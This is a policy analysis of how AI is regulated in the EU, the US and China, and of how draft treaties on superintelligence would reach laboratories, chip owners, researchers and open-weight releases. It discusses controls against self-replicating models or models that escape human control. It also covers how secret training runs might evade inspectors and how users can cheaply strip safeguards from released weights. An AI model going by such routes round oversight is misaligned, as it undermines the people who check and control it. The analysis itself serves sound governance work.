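The EU AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies to companies in all 27 member states without a national statute to implement it. National governments still have to appoint regulators and set detailed rules on penalties. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the act has banned eight practices:

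- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
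- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer people's race, politics, religion, trade union membership or sexuality
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack

The ban on live identification covers only its use, so a company may still sell the software. The other seven bans also apply to companies that put the systems they cover on the market.

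Some of the red lines that campaigners want worldwide are already law in the EU. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for international limits on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, and Article 5 of the AI Act covers at least part of each. But Article 5 does not mention the more catastrophic examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, such as systems that replicate themselves without authorisation.

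One EU government proposed a ban closer to those examples, on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that other EU laws seem to cover this danger well enough, but that the Commission will keep monitoring it.

### Two new bans and their test for safeguards

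In May 2025, most member states at a European Commission consultation saw no need to change the AI Act's list of banned practices. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had made it produce sexualised images of real women and children. In July the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December.

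The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had to account for general image generators, which can make these pictures but also have many lawful uses. A company may not sell a system intended to make them. It also may not sell a system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them without significant technical modification, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. A business that uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so to make these pictures.

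*Chapter II*, a legal guide to the act, states that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful. That is too strict for the two newest bans, because the ban on sexual images depends on consent and both bans take the developer's safeguards into account.

Lawmakers could use the same structure for a red line against model behaviour such as helping users make biological weapons. Under the biological weapons laws, prosecutors must usually prove a hostile purpose, which the maker of a general chatbot does not have. Under the EU's test, a regulator could instead show that ordinary users can repeatedly obtain the forbidden help and that the safeguards are poor. Developers would still not know what counts as "reasonable and adequate", at least until regulators and courts had decided some cases.

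### Foreign companies, open-source systems and individuals

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies when a foreign company's system produces output that people use in the EU. But a regulator may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European offices or assets.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service that it sells to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities fined it more than €90 million in total under data protection law. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Article 5 now bans this kind of scraping and allows larger fines, but it does not make fines easier to collect.

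AI systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt from much of the act, but not from Article 5. Someone who publishes an undressing program free of charge as part of a business can therefore break the law. A hobbyist with no commercial purpose might not be breaking it, because the act defines supplying a system to the market as a commercial activity. The act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, so member states need ordinary criminal law to punish them for misuse.

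The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market. A company could train a model intended for social scoring without breaking Article 5, as long as it did not release or use the model.

### Fines and enforcement in the EU

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion.

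According to the European Commission's report, the rules for enforcing Article 5 took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the first bans. In May, governments were still choosing the national authorities that would apply these rules, so those authorities have had at most four months to use their powers. People affected by a banned practice could already sue in national courts before August, because the bans apply directly.

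In the meantime, regulators acted against some of these systems under older laws. The Commission's investigation of Grok relies on the EU's law on online platforms. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, an undressing app run from the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' personal data.

Regulators also have to interpret Article 5 case by case. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding.

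The July amendment delayed other parts of the act. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, now have until 2027 or 2028 to meet the main requirements, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also gave more enforcement work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are published. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This part of the act lists no forbidden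 capabilities, so officials must judge each model's risks individually.

### Voluntary commitments and state laws in the United States

No US federal statute sets general safety rules for AI developers. The government relies largely on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The title is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

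On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines under the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord does not prohibit any system, and missing a deadline is not in itself illegal. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that falsely advertised its compliance could still face a lawsuit. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

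State laws do bind the largest developers, but they mostly require disclosure.

| State | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
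| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year |

The first two rows and the Illinois start date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each company writes its own framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework. If a laboratory promises in its framework never to train a self-copying model, the state can enforce that promise, but the company can remove it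 by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change.

Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with changes that removed the prohibition. The final act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

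Since January 2026, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has banned people and companies from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Unlike Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the Texas law covers development as well as release and use. But the state must prove intent, so the law would rarely apply to a company that builds a dangerous general-purpose model by accident or through carelessness.

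### Registration and licensing in China

China regulates chatbots and similar products mainly when a company offers them to the public. Under interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies may also need the licences required of other internet businesses, such as those for publishing news.

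To register a chatbot, a company gives the regulator's provincial office information about its training data, its safeguards and the results of its own tests. A technical standard issued in 2024 recommends that the company keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and that the model give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Officials also question the model themselves before sending the application to Beijing. This is in practice a licensing system, although the rules call it registration, because a company has to wait for approval before launching. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

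The 2023 rules also prohibit services from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes terrorism or discriminates on grounds such as ethnicity. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend its service, and can have a foreign service blocked.

Most of these bans cover the content a chatbot produces for the public, not the risk that its developer could lose control of it. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a framework that discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is not binding. The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their systems to the public in China. A laboratory in Hangzhou could train a self-copying model for internal use without registering it under those rules, though other Chinese laws might apply.

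### Which rules could carry an international ban

If the EU, the United States and China agreed to prohibit models that can copy themselves without human authorisation, each would need to add to its existing rules.

| Existing rule | What it prohibits now | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Nothing | Enough ratifications, and a protocol that requires parties to apply the ban to companies |
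| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ten practices | A new entry that also covers training and internal use |
| White House Accord | Nothing | A federal statute that makes the ban binding |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No AI system or use | A prohibition in a new federal or state law |
| China's generative AI rules | Certain content | A test for the forbidden capability, and coverage of models that are not public |

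The EU has the most suitable law for the task. Article 5 of the AI Act already binds companies directly, and regulators can impose large fines for violations. Only the European Parliament and the member states can change its list of banned practices, but they can act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the wider package of amendments in November 2025, and the final version, which included the two new bans, became law in July 2026.

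China could probably move faster, because its internet regulator can issue rules without waiting for the national legislature. The regulator could make companies test for self-copying as they now test for forbidden content. Outsiders might struggle to check the results, because companies give their test records to the regulator, not to other governments.

In the United States, a treaty would normally need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and a separate statute to create criminal penalties for developers. California, where many of the leading laboratories have offices, could pass its own ban, but a company could train the banned model in another state. The state disclosure laws would still be useful after a federal ban, because incident reports and audits could reveal violations. The auditors that companies must hire under the accord could also check for violations if Congress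 enacted a prohibition.

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

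US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement between the US and China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Two years earlier, both governments had included in their published accounts an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

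A spoken agreement can bind states. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties but leaves open the legal force of spoken ones, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to its foreign minister's spoken assurance about Greenland. But a court would need to know what the leaders said and whether they meant to create a legal obligation. Bessent's short description does not establish either.

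The reported agreement would also do little to restrict private developers. It concerns decisions by armed forces, so a company could still sell an autonomous weapon system or train a model that escapes human control. China's broader phrase could cover civilian AI, but neither government has announced a law that would make it binding on companies.

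## Draft AI treaties: how they would reach laboratories, chip owners and researchers

Most AI rules now in force apply when a company releases or uses a system, so a laboratory can often train a dangerous model and keep it for its own use. Several draft treaties, which no state has signed, would apply earlier, during training or before anyone has enough chips to begin.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an international agency with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature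 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised the draft that November. In the revision, only the United States and China sit on the council at first, and each has a veto.

Each party must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence in its jurisdiction, the same words as in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No prosecutor could prove that about an unfinished model, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Many courts would be reluctant to convict someone on presumed intent, so a national statute would do better to make exceeding the limit an offence in itself.

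### Compute thresholds as a treaty limit

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. The revised draft has three:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
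| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, and an inspector can check the estimate. Arms control has used numerical limits before, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

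The limit of 10^24 training operations is strict. The EU's rules for the largest models start at 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which a Chinese and an American company released for free in 2025, took roughly four and five times the limit, respectively. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train new ones with as much computation.

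Other proposals set very different limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds ranging from 10^21 operations, in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

Any fixed threshold also loses its effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds with immediate effect, but the council must approve the change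 after 30 days.

Countries would have to update their laws whenever the treaty's threshold changed. Many have not updated their chemical weapons laws to cover the Novichok agents that the Chemical Weapons Convention's parties added to its lists. A statute could avoid this delay by referring to the treaty's current threshold instead of copying the number, although some constitutions may not allow an outside body to change a criminal law.

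### One training run, from the treaty to the laboratory

Suppose Country A joins the revised agreement, and a company there wants to train a model with 3 × 10^23 operations. The company plans to use 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about three and a half days.

Article IV binds only Country A, which must report the run in advance and must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. Country A therefore needs a statute that requires the company to disclose its plans and punishes it for breaking the limits. The article does not specify penalties, so a government might argue that modest fines are enough. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites American precedents for binding companies this way. Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone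 layer.

The company then needs what amounts to a licence. It gives its regulator the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and the regulator passes these to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and Country A cannot overrule them. The earlier version was easier on companies because an international agency reviewed the plans, and they counted as approved if it did not respond within 30 days.

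The data centre is under constant watch. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They may not take data away, but the company must hand over copies of the partly trained model on request. If the model shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause.

If the company later wants to use 2 × 10^24 operations, nobody in Country A can license the run. The technical body can allow exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, but the United States or China can veto them. A secret run on the same chips would take more than three weeks, and the inspectors should notice it. Country A would then have to stop the run and report it. If Country A protected the company instead, the council could demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

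The draft does not settle whether Country A is in breach if the company deceives competent inspectors. "Not permit" could require the state to guarantee the result or only to make a serious effort. The Biological Weapons Convention left much the same question open in 1972.

### How the draft would reach chip owners

Governments cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft covers any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule on remote access starts to apply at about 47 times that capacity.

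*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives each party 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. The party must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot declare chips broken and repair them later.

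Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. The times in this table are for chips that use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Authorities should have found it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
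| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would look for chips using manufacturers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Owners could keep ownership of their chips, but a university with 50 of them might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. If the American government took the chips outright, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

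Companies in other industries already accept constant inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector present. But those inspectors work for the company's own government. Under the revised draft, American companies would have to let Chinese officials examine their training code, and vice versa.

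### How the draft would reach researchers

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let people train dangerous models below the thresholds. The earlier version covers any improvement in the methods used to make leading models, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The narrower revision covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect, and does not restrict most research on specific applications.

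Each party must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises those who do banned work. It must also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing that work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. To encourage people to report violations, the draft voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them and promises them asylum.

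Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could plausibly track the most important of them. But they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI without being noticed. In the United States, the ban on publishing would also face the free-speech objections that Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government tried to enforce that rule against a magazine in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

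Monitoring researchers will also be less useful if AI does the research. The draft assumes that models from mid-2025 could do little to help build superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to look for new training runs. But Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already said in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. If existing models can do the forbidden research, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them, which would be more invasive.

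### Audits by a network of national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "conditional" treaty. A company could train a model above a compute threshold if it passed audits of the model, its information security and its management. Britain, Japan and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI. A network of these institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

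Governments may find this approach easier to accept because it builds on existing institutes and does not assume that every model above a set size is too dangerous. But it relies on tests that are not yet good enough. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. A model that fails a biology test probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

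When test results are unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. If the institutes instead had to show that a model is dangerous, a company could keep training while experts disagreed.

The institutes would also need legal power over companies. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, notes that an American order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Congress would have to pass a law before the American institute could order a company to pause. Every other member would need a similar law making the network's decisions binding on its own companies.

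### Withholding chips from countries without adequate laws

In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Under a similar plan that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, certified countries would also refuse to import goods made with the help of AI in uncertified ones.

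Belfield's plan would penalise governments that fail to regulate, as well as those that fail to sign. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can trade freely in listed chemicals with other parties even if it has never passed the required laws. Under Belfield's plan, a country that wanted to host data centres would have to legislate first, so its technology companies would have a reason to demand the law.

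Such a ban is practical because only a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Their own draft would also deny AI chips to states outside the agreement in nearly all cases.

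The threat would have less effect on China, which makes some AI chips of its own. The United States already withholds its best chips from China for reasons unrelated to Chinese safety rules. It could offer to relax those controls in return for regulation, but would have to give up part of its lead. No outside agency could easily cut off American laboratories. The plan would therefore work best on countries that buy chips but do not make them.

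### A Resolution 1540 for AI

Some proposals would extend Resolution 1540 to AI. The Security Council would order every UN member, including those that refused to join a treaty, to control private developers.

A narrow version would cover AI that helps people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Someone who deliberately builds a model to help terrorists make nerve gas is probably already an accomplice under the laws that the resolution requires. A company that makes a general chatbot is not an accomplice, because it does not intend to help them. States must also control "related materials", but that term covers only technology that appears in multilateral agreements or on national control lists. Neither the Wassenaar lists nor the American list currently includes model weights. The Council could add models with specific dangerous abilities if someone could reliably test for them.

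A broad version would ban dangerous AI itself, which the Council would have to define. In 2004 the Council could rely on decades of weapons treaties, but no treaty yet defines a forbidden AI system. A compute threshold would be clear but soon out of date. A ban on models that can copy themselves would last longer, but inspectors would need an agreed test of what counts as copying.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto either version, and four of the five host prominent AI developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, DeepSeek in China, Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom and Mistral in France. President Trump has told the UN that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI.

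The permanent members would be more likely to agree if the new resolution kept the old exemption for anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. The United States could then license OpenAI to build a system that the resolution barred unlicensed companies from building, so the resolution would ban only unlicensed development and would not be a red line. It would still be worth having, because every country would need a licensing law and a company could not escape the rule by moving to a country without one.

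The existing committee, which is short of experts and has no permanent chair, could not enforce even that. Its experts could record whether a country had passed an AI licensing law, much as they do for weapons laws, but they have no power to enter a data centre and no way to count the operations in a training run. The Council would therefore need to create a separate technical body.

### Koonin's case that nobody can verify AI development

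Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any treaty could control the development of advanced AI. He argues that nuclear inspections work, though imperfectly, because making a bomb takes rare materials and large plants. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies can at least screen orders for dangerous DNA. AI, in his view, leaves even less evidence. A determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

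That describes copying a model well, but training a leading one takes far more. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. This would take more than 12 years on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft.

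If a developer rented more chips, the cloud company would know who the customer was. An outsider might mistake the work for weather forecasting, but an inspector inside the data center would have better evidence. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that run a finished one, so inspectors could look for that traffic or make owners install slower connections.

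Verification is less convincing for smaller secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A single data centre with 100,000 of them would be hard to hide, but *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* concedes that inspectors might miss one with 1,000. A data centre that size could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A higher threshold would therefore be much easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous models.

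Koonin also expects governments to cheat or withdraw, because AI promises military advantages and democracies would obey the rules more openly than authoritarian states. Placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres would reduce this problem, if both governments let them in. Koonin adds that doctors, farmers and software developers would resist any lasting limit on a technology that helps them. The draft lets people keep using existing models, but they would give up most improvements, possibly for decades. This objection is harder to answer than the technical one, because even perfect inspections would not keep voters in favour of the treaty.

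Niall Ferguson, Koonin's colleague at Hoover, disagrees with him and draws on Cold War history to argue for arms control between the United States and China. But Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. MIRI's draft also relies on such analogies, but its case for verification is based more on how companies make and use chips.

### Regulators captured by their own industry

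A government that signs a treaty may still be lenient with its leading companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act and suggested codes of conduct instead. The French company Mistral had lobbied against such rules, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was one of its advisers. The final act included binding rules, partly because 24 other governments and the European Parliament also took part in the decision.

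A regulator can favour its industry without being lobbied, because the government sees the companies as a source of national power. Koonin says President Trump withdrew a stronger draft of the June 2026 order because he did not want to impede American leadership in AI. But a government that protects its companies from regulation may still act against them when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 the administration also issued the export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

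Foreign inspectors are one safeguard, since they have little reason to protect a rival country's company. The network of institutes could adopt a milder form by having each institute audit companies in other countries, much as the Financial Action Task Force sends foreign experts to assess a country's banking rules.

A different weakness of the revised MIRI draft is that the United States and China could raise the thresholds together if both wanted larger models, and could amend the agreement without any other party's consent. A country that objected could withdraw after 12 months, but it would first have to destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over. India complained in 2004 that the Security Council was legislating for everyone else, and the same complaint could be made about the draft's council, which would start with only two members.

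### Companies that move abroad

A laboratory that wants to escape a treaty needs a country that will protect it and supply enough chips and electricity. MIRI's draft would make this difficult by requiring member governments to track chips and keep them from states outside the agreement. It also covers projects spread across several countries. If a company in one country hired a researcher in another to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part under its own control.

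Researchers can move more easily than data centres. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments funded a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar incentives could keep AI researchers from joining forbidden projects.

The hardest case would be a country outside the agreement that already had plenty of chips and wanted to host the laboratory. The draft would start with sanctions, but it authorises cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centre as a last resort, even in a country that never joined. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

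Parties could promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that has not joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes are evidence that powerful states might act this way, but they do not show that the law allows it.

### Whether governments will agree only after a crisis

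Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for the agreement they propose. They suggest that the United States and China begin with joint declarations, secure communication lines and notice of large training runs. A more pessimistic view is that governments will agree to real limits only after a disaster.

Some historical evidence supports this. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months after A. Q. Khan's confession. States adopted two conventions on nuclear emergencies five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, but these required governments to warn and help one another and did not ban any reactor. The leaders who called for control of AI in September 2026 also cited real incidents, but produced only a non-binding statement.

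A crisis would not remove the practical obstacles either. *Treaty-Following AI*, an analysis on the Institute for Law & AI's website, points out that governments negotiating in good faith would still have to accept intrusive monitoring and trust one another to keep sharing the benefits of AI. Some might respond by building more powerful systems for their own defence.

Waiting would also make an agreement harder to enforce, because more chips would be in circulation and each would be more powerful. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to control its use as well as stop new training.

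Governments can prepare for a ban before they agree on one. Japan passed its chemical weapons law within weeks of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack because officials had already drafted it. A government could now draft a law on large training runs and require owners of big chip clusters to register the clusters, which would give future inspectors a list to start from.

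## Open-weight models and individual developers

On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anyone can now download the model, run it and change it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that in early December the model led all open-weight models on a broad index of tests. A ban on such a model would have to bind people in many countries who have never dealt with its developer.

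### From Moonshot to the people who use its model

Moonshot, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, is under Chinese jurisdiction, and nobody else can test the model before outsiders have it. The company says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, the July model on which K3.1 Pro is based, had solved 33.3%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the increase. A treaty could require China to make its developers pass an independent test before they publish weights.

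Hugging Face is an American company, so an American court can order it to delete a file. The company knows which account uploaded a model and how often people download it, but not what the model can do unless someone tests it. The site hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, so the company could not test them all. A ban could require it to hold back very large new models until a government body has tested them, and to remove any that the body forbids.

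Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. It is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and would take about 20 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold in memory. Most people therefore pay a cloud company to run it for them. That company is subject to the laws of the country where it is based and the country where its servers are. It knows which model it is running and who is paying, and it can often check requests for signs of misuse. A ban could require it to refuse to run forbidden models.

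K3's licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, as most cloud companies' revenue does. This gives the American government more power over these companies, because a contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, and the Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from rival countries. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might treat a free download as exempt "information" instead.

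The people who modify a model may live anywhere, and each is under the jurisdiction of their own country. Some compress models to run on cheaper hardware, and others fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of examples. *GLM-5.3*, the Hugging Face page of another leading Chinese model, lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The version counts include only those that people uploaded. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, one set of compressed files had 74,544 downloads eight days after the release. People who fine-tune a model know what they trained it on, but may not know how the training changed its other abilities. A ban could forbid them to add a prohibited ability or to remove the safeguards against one.

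Individual users know what they intend to do with a model, and they can run it on their own computers without anyone else knowing. The most powerful models cannot run on home hardware, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best model for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top model on one index, and the best for a single server scores about ten points below. In practice, a state can punish users who cause harm but can rarely stop them beforehand. A 2026 report by the US House's Homeland Security and China committees describes attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. South Korea had no control over the developers of either the tool or the model.

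### Why publication cannot be undone

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ban a user, fix a weak safeguard or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model. The House committees put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

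In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people copy a file from one another without a central website. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recover the ones people had already saved.

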